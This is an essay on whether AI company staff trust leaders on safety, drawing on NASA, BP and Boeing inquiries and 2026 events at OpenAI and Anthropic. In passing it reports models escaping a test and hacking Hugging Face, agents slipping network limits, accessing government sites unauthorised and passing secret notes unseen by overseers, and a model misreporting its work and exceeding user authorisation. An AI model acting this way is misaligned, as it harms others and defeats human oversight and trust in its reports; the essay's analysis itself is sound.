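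In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The investigating board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It found that habits from before the Challenger accident had returned, including too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded.

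Grounding the shuttles for 32 months was very expensive, but almost any leader would have done it after millions of people had seen one destroyed. Staff could therefore learn little from the decision about what would happen once the pressure returned.

### One policy at five refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under the former Secretary of State James Baker at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. In May 2006 it surveyed 7,451 of their 10,298 employees and contractors about process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks.

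All five refineries stated the same principle, "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". The table gives the share of operators (the staff who run the equipment) who took the unfavourable view on each point.

| Operators' view | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management doesn't back process safety with actions | 12% | 17% | 16% | 29% | 54% |
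| Operational pressure leads to cutting corners | 11% | 19% | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| The culture doesn't encourage raising concerns | 1% | 8% | 9% | 23% | 30% |
| After an incident, management doesn't put fixing the hazard ahead of blame | 7% | 16% | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| I can't challenge refinery management without fear | 14% | 21% | 16% | 43% | 52% |

Operators at Texas City and Toledo were the most likely to doubt management's priorities and the most afraid to speak up. This fits the idea that staff infer what management ranks first and then keep quiet, although a general grievance against the company could produce the same answers. In interviews, workers at both sites said that some incidents went unreported because workers feared blame or thought nothing would happen. Some Texas City managers agreed that workers had stopped raising concerns because they thought nothing would happen.

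At the Toledo refinery, 54% of operators doubted that management backed safety with actions, but only 12% of operations managers did. An executive who relied on her managers' impressions would have had little idea of the problem.

The panel's account of budgets and bonuses suggests how operators reached their view. Texas City's previous owner, Amoco, had cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP then challenged each refinery to cut its budget by another 25% without jeopardising the plant's integrity. In October 2002, managers told Texas City to go into "crisis mode" on its budget without compromising safety. Both instructions asked for savings and safety, but only the savings had a target that someone would check.

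Until 2006, managers' performance contracts and the refineries' bonus schemes rewarded low injury rates but had no real measure of process safety. Some refineries also paid staff for finishing maintenance shutdowns on time. Injury rates improved, and executives took this as a sign that the refineries were safe from explosions too.

BP had raised the refineries' budgets every year since 2002, though the panel thought the company had not acted urgently enough. Whether BP deliberately underspent is disputed. CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of this, while the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The panel itself said only that it lacked the information to decide, and its terms of reference barred it from apportioning blame. In March 2007, the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational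 and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* traced the disaster to failings throughout the company. BP's chief executive, John Browne, conceded that process safety "wasn't excellent enough" and promised to carry out the panel's recommendations, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

BP kept its formal policies throughout. It had 18 official "Group values", one of them about health and safety, and a confidential hotline. The hotline received two reports about process safety from the five refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted it was anonymous. At the Toledo refinery, consultants had found in 2004 that telling workers "safety is number one" when it wasn't had made them more cynical.

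Of the sites in these inquiries, Carson comes closest to having a leader who accepted costs for safety. Interviewees remembered a poor safety culture there in the 1990s, under its previous owner, ARCO. After three serious incidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made it clear that he would tolerate no more, told staff they could report concerns without reprisal, and got ARCO to fund the work. Many interviewees credited him with turning the refinery around. He may deserve only part of the credit, because they were recalling events from eight years earlier and Carson also had regulators on site almost daily. Texas City, by contrast, had eight plant managers in six years, so staff had little chance to see a stable pattern in any of them.

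### New safety programmes at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kroll and colleagues argue that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the plane. After the crashes, the company set up a board committee on safety, a reporting portal called Speak Up and a chief safety officer. Its board gained the power to take back executives' bonuses over safety violations.

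Congress ordered an outside review by a panel of experts. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, published it in February 2024 as *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. It reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and found employees throughout the company who doubted that the new safety programme would last.

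Boeing employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. But managers who decided pay and promotions could also be assigned to investigate reports from their own part of the company. Some engineers and inspectors who approve work on the FAA's behalf described changes to their assignments that they had not requested, made after they raised concerns about interference. Boeing had reorganised this group to protect its independence. The panel thought the new arrangement was better, but retaliation through salaries and layoffs was still possible.

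The panel also calculated that product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. In August 2023, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". Staff would learn more about Boeing's priorities from the bonus share than from either wording, although executives also had other reasons to avoid another crash, including the value of their shares.

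Boeing said it had more work to do and would learn from the findings, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged staff to speak up, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations, and it is tracking Boeing's progress. The evidence is limited because the panel mostly described what "some" or "many" employees said, without counting them, and because some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

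### Signs of the same process at AI companies

No one has carried out an inquiry like these into an AI company's culture, so the evidence consists of news reports and statements by former employees.

After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, members of its safety team told the Washington Post that they had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. The company fit the tests into one week, according to Futurism. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team said that rehearsals had left enough time to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the schedule had been too tight and said the team had concluded that it should not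 do this again.

One rushed test is an exception, but rushing would be normalised if the next short schedule met less resistance because GPT-4o had caused no catastrophe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to assess new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both may be true, and a reader would need to know what the testers left out to judge whether the standard had fallen.

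Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control very capable AI, and resigned that same May. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, adding that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike's co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week but wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as the more careful company, so he was no longer a neutral witness, though that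 doesn't make his account wrong.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, publicly resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote to colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He also described pressures to set aside what matters most, but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving or name a decision in which Anthropic had put something else ahead of safety. Anthropic's own scaling policy acknowledges that safety work can conflict with commercial priorities. Sharma's letter adds a personal account of that conflict, but little about how the company resolves it.

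In the same week, the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to keep its work true to its founding mission. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became the company's chief futurist. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive in January over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. Outsiders can't tell whether her objections played any part in the firing, and her colleagues may not be able to either. That uncertainty might discourage others from objecting to a launch.

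When a company closes a safety team, it can argue that safety staff have more influence inside the groups that build products. The interview studies give this some support, since ethics specialists could find problems alone but needed a product team to fix them. But BP's experience suggests that spreading experts out can also weaken their influence. BP had spread its process safety experts across seven parts of the company, and the Baker panel found that this produced "a number of weak process safety voices", while three senior managers with budgets and production to think about made the important decisions. Whether members of OpenAI's former safety team still take part in launch decisions therefore matters more than whether they still have their own team.

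### Could the inquiries be misleading?

Investigators study organisations after a disaster. If 80% of large engineering organisations work under heavy schedule pressure, inquiries into ten disasters would find it in about eight, even if pressure had no effect on safety. Investigators also know the outcome, so an ordinary compromise can look like an obvious mistake.

The BP survey partly avoids this problem because it included four refineries where the explosion did not happen. Staff at one of them, Toledo, gave worse answers than staff at Texas City on most questions. The panel also found that staff at every refinery, including the best, tolerated serious departures from safe practice. A poor culture may raise the risk of a disaster, but disasters are rare enough that the refinery with the worst culture may not be the first to have one. The panel ran its survey 14 months after the explosion,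 and nobody had asked the same questions before. The deaths may have caused some of the distrust at Texas City, and some earlier distrust may have faded as BP spent more.

Departing staff are an even less reliable sample. If 900 of an AI company's 1,000 employees trust its leaders on safety, but only doubters who leave publish letters, every letter will be critical. Non-disclosure agreements can bias the sample the other way, as in the interview studies. The letters are better evidence when they describe specific events that others can check, as the accounts of GPT-4o's testing do but Sharma's letter doesn't.

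Fast companies can also be careful, as the survey by Ghezzi and colleagues suggested. Cherry Point had the best safety culture of BP's five refineries, but its staff gave worse answers than the five-refinery average to three of four questions about pressure to work overtime. The panel treated this as a hazard, and the refinery's managers agreed. Yet almost none of its operators, who worked long hours, thought the refinery discouraged people from raising concerns. A short testing schedule at an AI company is therefore weak evidence of a bad culture until one knows what happens when a tester asks for more time.

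## Have staff believed AI companies that delayed launches for safety?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training on some of their models while they tightened security, and OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned launch. The employees who have spoken out since then are mostly unconvinced. The leader of OpenAI's safety reports resigned the same week the company shelved the model. In November, employees of both companies told a reporter they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Neither company has published staff surveys from before and after a delay, so outsiders can't tell how many other employees agree.

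### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

After its models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

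On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

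OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the Critical level and that the new safeguards were good enough to release it. It limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September.

Soon afterwards, an agent slipped through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped that training run and halted similar work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. About a week later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was less reliable at reporting what it had done and sometimes went beyond what the user had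 authorised without asking. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited weeks for a better model.

### What the delays cost

The August pause does only moderately well on the four tests of a costly signal: the size of the loss, the leaders' freedom to choose, what staff could see, and what other motives might explain the decision. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but that estimate doesn't cover the pause itself. Work on products for customers continued, so OpenAI gave up research time but few immediate sales. Its announcements don't give Astra's original launch date, so outsiders can't use them to work out how long the delay was.

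OpenAI's monitoring overhead is roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If monitored work took up a tenth of a company's computing power, the overhead would be 2% of the total. But OpenAI's overhead recurs every week, and by Zohar and Luria's theory such regular evidence might teach researchers more than a single pause.

OpenAI's leaders also had limited freedom in August because, as Forlini points out, the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of their priorities, although someone still had to decide that the test results were serious enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before it was certain, when it could have kept testing in private, and that choice is better evidence of its priorities than the pause that followed.

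The company gave two accounts of its reason. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it wrote that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems. Both accounts can be true, since the safeguards cover more than the pause did, but an employee who had read only the announcements would struggle to tell which event mattered more.

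The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a launch month and had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has unveiled products in the past. The published accounts mention no regulator or rule that required the decision.

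Staff could also see why OpenAI had made the decision. The company acted on concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and named the behaviour that had failed. For a tester at OpenAI, this is close to the invented example of the executive who held the hospital launch and told everyone about the Spanish dose answers, because colleagues had brought bad news shortly before a launch and the company had dropped it.

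However, a purely commercial company might have made the same decision. Customers who let an agent work unsupervised would be angry to find that it had exceeded its instructions and misreported the result. GPT-6.1 Astra was in some respects a worse product as well as a less safe one, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

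### Other reasons to slow down

The most obvious rival explanation for the August pause is the Hugging Face attack. Almost any company would stop and check its systems after its models had hacked another company, just as NASA grounded the shuttles after Challenger. Some insiders seem to have seen it this way. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time the companies should act before an incident.

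The attack is a weaker explanation for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed internal tests that the public didn't know about. But by then OpenAI had disclosed further incidents, including agents that accessed government websites without permission, and politicians were paying attention. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. Both companies also face a voluntary federal review of their models. The government hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether officials influenced either delay.

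A planned share sale could push a company to delay a launch or to rush it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A delay helps reassure governments but makes it harder to convince investors. It would be strong evidence of sincerity if the leaders expected investors to punish them for it, and almost none if they expected investors to be relieved.

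Invented numbers can illustrate these doubts. Suppose an employee thinks 60% of leaders who put safety first would have paused in August, and so would 50% of other leaders, because the attack left them little choice. She thinks 60% of leaders who put safety first would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, compared with 20% of other leaders. If she began the summer 50% confident that her leaders put safety first, and treats the two decisions as independent, she should end it 78% confident. A colleague who makes the same assumptions but began at 10% should end at 29%. He would still tell a reporter that he doesn't trust the executives, although both employees reasoned correctly from the same events.

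### Did the pause keep researchers from leaving?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks OpenAI's staff believed the company when it paused in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which don't behave as their developers intend, and argued that even more researchers would have left without it. By then OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, a former leader of its safety teams and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam.

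His claim is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe the resignations that the pause prevented. A count of departures from safety teams in the months before and after August would help, but OpenAI hasn't published one. At least one more senior resignation has been reported since then. Not all departures are protests, though. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information.

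If Freedman is right, the motive isn't entirely bad, because leaders who pause for fear of losing researchers show those researchers that their concerns affect decisions. A tester who doubts the executives' sincerity could still reasonably decide that it's worth objecting, as long as the company needs people like him. Researchers would have less influence if AI systems took over more of the research, or if the most worried researchers had already left.

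### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, five days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that he had resigned that week and that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

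David Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's leaders for an approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", rather than for insincerity. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that agents that take actions in the world need a system more like an airport's, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

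By this standard, a company that pauses after a break-in is still waiting for something to go wrong before it acts. Its leaders could accept a real loss every time and still not satisfy him, because he wants them to spend the money earlier. The four tests help staff judge whether leaders are willing to give something up for safety, but not whether they are any good at preventing harm. A pause may even lower staff's confidence in leaders' ability to prevent it. Employees learned over the summer that agents had been leaving one another secret notes on a message board that OpenAI didn't know about, and that the company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

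OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI cites the delays as proof of a good culture, but if Robinson is right, a company with a good culture would seldom need an emergency pause.

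Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and his team's job was to explain the models to outsiders, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. His view of the technical risks is therefore partly second-hand, but he was well placed to see how launches were run. He was also sceptical about catastrophic risk when he joined in 2023, so he didn't arrive expecting the worst.

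The senior safety employee felt he ought to have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but he left because he considered this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He reached this conclusion in a year when the company had paused training twice. He may have made up his mind before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case that decision could not have persuaded him.

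### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. Meanwhile, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won a large lead with consumers.

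In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected companies access for testing, with up to $100 million in usage credits (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In June it released a safer version of its most capable hacking model, and a manager called the release "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

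Anthropic's staff kept using its strongest models. The company's August risk report described heavy internal use of Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that uses an unsold model to build its next one gives up revenue but keeps much of the competitive advantage. Anthropic also said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never meant to release, so keeping it off the market isn't a sacrifice.

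On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic had less reason to pause if its controls really were better, so its refusal doesn't by itself show that safety was a low priority.

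About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan doesn't give the dates of the pause, but if it lasted several weeks and ended by early September, it probably overlapped with the statement that no pause was required. The statement and the pause may have concerned different models. Anthropic's staff would have known whether they did, and those who saw a contradiction had a reason to read the next announcement more carefully.

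Anthropic also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. The six-week pretraining delay, which allowed time for more security work, came later that year. The table applies the four tests to Anthropic's decisions.

| Anthropic's decision | Loss it accepted | Free choice? | Could staff see it? | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not releasing Claude, 2022 | A head start in chatbots, though nobody knew its value | Yes | Yes, but most of today's staff joined later | A small company with little capacity to serve customers |
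| Limiting Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sales to the general public | Apparently | Yes, with the reason | Fear of blame for hacks; testers may become customers |
| Moving 150 engineers, from April 2026 | Slower work on products | Yes | Yes, colleagues changed jobs | Protecting its own technology |
| Pausing training, summer 2026 | Several weeks of research | Limited by the incidents | Probably | Public pressure; planned share sale |
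| Delaying pretraining by six weeks | A later next model | Yes, by its own account | Probably | Planned share sale; other causes of delay |

The transfer of engineers may be the most persuasive of these to staff. It began before the July incidents, took people off work that earns money, and was easy for colleagues to see. The 2022 decision may have sacrificed more, but leaders show their priorities by the loss they expect when they decide, and few people in early 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become. Staff who joined later know that decision as a company legend, and Schein ranks legends among the weaker ways to shape a culture.

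### What staff of both companies have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, about a week after the company disclosed its pause. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety, according to PBS (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. The pause had evidently not persuaded any of the three that Anthropic put safety ahead of competition, though Coxon may have decided to leave before he heard how long it lasted.

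*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, gives the widest account of staff opinion. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described a growing belief that some unreleased models could never be safe to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

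An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", citing the pretraining delay as an example. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that neither reply directly addresses the fear about profits.

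Anonymous sources can establish that a belief exists inside a company, especially when many people describe it separately to the same reporter. They can't show how common it is, because contented staff have little reason to call a reporter or publish a resignation letter. Mills doesn't count how many of the two dozen feared that the pursuit of profit threatened safety, or separate OpenAI's staff from Anthropic's. Some of the sources who described the debate over training worked at neither company. Readers also can't tell whether a source tests models or only heard about the tests secondhand. But anonymity lets people speak who would otherwise lose their jobs, and an employer's staff survey might miss them.

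The report also mixes employees' trust in their leaders with their fear of the models. An employee may trust her executives more than she did in June and still be more frightened, because the models have become more capable and harder to control. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that the mood among people he knew at AI companies began to change in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and attributed this to what they saw in internal tests. He is relying on personal contacts, but if he is right, some of the alarm in November was about the technology and would have existed under any leaders.

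Employees may also trust their leaders' intentions but doubt that those leaders are free to act on them. Over the summer, more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. Staff who thought their leaders were simply greedy would hardly expect them to sign, and the request for government help suggests that staff weren't confident their companies would always stop in time on their own.

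## What happened when AI companies' leaders turned down profitable uses?

A company usually still earns the money from a launch it delays, but it may never earn the money from a customer it turns away, and a powerful customer can retaliate. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to shut the company out of military work. The refusal does better on the four tests than any of the delays of 2026. There is little public evidence of what Anthropic's own employees concluded from it, but employees of its rivals reacted within days, hundreds of them in writing.

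### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Military and intelligence staff were soon using Claude on classified networks to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The Pentagon then told its AI suppliers that it wanted their models for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked for two written exceptions.

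The company's chief executive refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department), Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

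By then the Pentagon had threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to make it remove its limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain label, which the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) points out. The formal letter that followed was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's second statement, *Where things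 stand with the Department of War* (2026).

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. The table draws on two legal summaries, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

| | Military procurement law (Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
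|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
| Ruling on the label | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the judges thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
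| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the label | The label remains in force |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the government has urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has stopped using Claude for military work. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

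### The Pentagon's case

Defence officials told Semafor that the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. Amodei's example of purchased data is a partial counterexample, since the government can buy such data legally. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, and called its demand "a simple, common-sense request", according to Security Management.

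The officials have a stronger argument about who should decide. Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. On this view, an elected government should decide how the military fights because, unlike a software supplier, it answers to voters for those decisions.

The appeals court accepted a more practical argument, finding it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority also held that the law doesn't require a supplier to mean harm. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that one potential operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, however, and the government had dropped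 its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Michael says its terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, while Amodei says the company's only concerns were the two exceptions.

Seventeen former national security officials have asked the appeals court to reconsider. They point out that Hegseth announced the label four days before he made the formal finding meant to justify it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argue that no company can keep a promise to develop products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring this penalty.

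An engineer who agrees with the Pentagon that a hesitant model would endanger soldiers may not see Anthropic's refusal as the safer choice. She would learn from it that her leaders keep their word under pressure, which is behavioural integrity, but not that they put safety first.

### How strong a signal was the refusal?

The contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and one investor called it "really just one contract". But Anthropic's leaders also knew about the threatened label when they refused. If they saw a 10% chance that it would eventually cost them $5 billion of business, that threat alone would carry an expected loss of $500 million, two and a half times the value of the contract. Anthropic now says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă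 Claude*, but it made that estimate during a lawsuit in which it benefits from a large figure.

The clearest difference from the training pauses is that no regulator, accident or safety framework required Anthropic's leaders to refuse, and the government was pressing them hard to agree. But Anthropic had never allowed the two uses in its earlier contracts, so agreeing would have been a visible retreat.

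Amodei published his reasons, so staff could also see the decision and read why he made it. A leader who only wanted to avoid the work could have let the contract lapse and said little. This openness may have added to the loss. Defence officials told Axios they thought he was trying to impress his own employees and engineers at rival companies, and that he should have walked away more quietly. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, also traced the punishment to Anthropic's public statements and, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), called it "unlawful retaliation".

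The officials' suspicion points to the main rival motive, which is financial. Fortune (2026) noted on the day of the deadline that giving in could have lost Amodei the trust of talented people who had joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety. Staff can rely on this motive, which Kreps described, only until someone offers a contract worth more than the company's reputation.

Customers rewarded the refusal too. Within days Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale, so the dispute didn't ruin it, although nobody can say how much it would have raised otherwise. These gains weaken the refusal as a signal only if the leaders expected them. They may have hoped for some goodwill, but it is hard to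 believe that in February they expected app downloads to make up for an order to every federal agency.

Amodei justified the weapons exception by saying that today's models aren't reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. An employee who opposes autonomous weapons on principle should therefore expect Anthropic to drop the exception as its models improve, and the company has published no test for when that would happen. The surveillance exception doesn't depend on reliability, so better models wouldn't remove it.

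The weapons exception may be the more reassuring of the two for people who test models, though, because Amodei told a very powerful customer that the product wasn't ready for the job. The tester at the invented company wants his executive to tell the hospital group the same thing.

### What Anthropic's employees made of it

Some Anthropic employees were upset before the refusal because, according to Axios, they had learned that the military used Claude in the January operation in Venezuela in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Amodei may have been responding to them as well as leading them, and outsiders can't tell how much he did of each.

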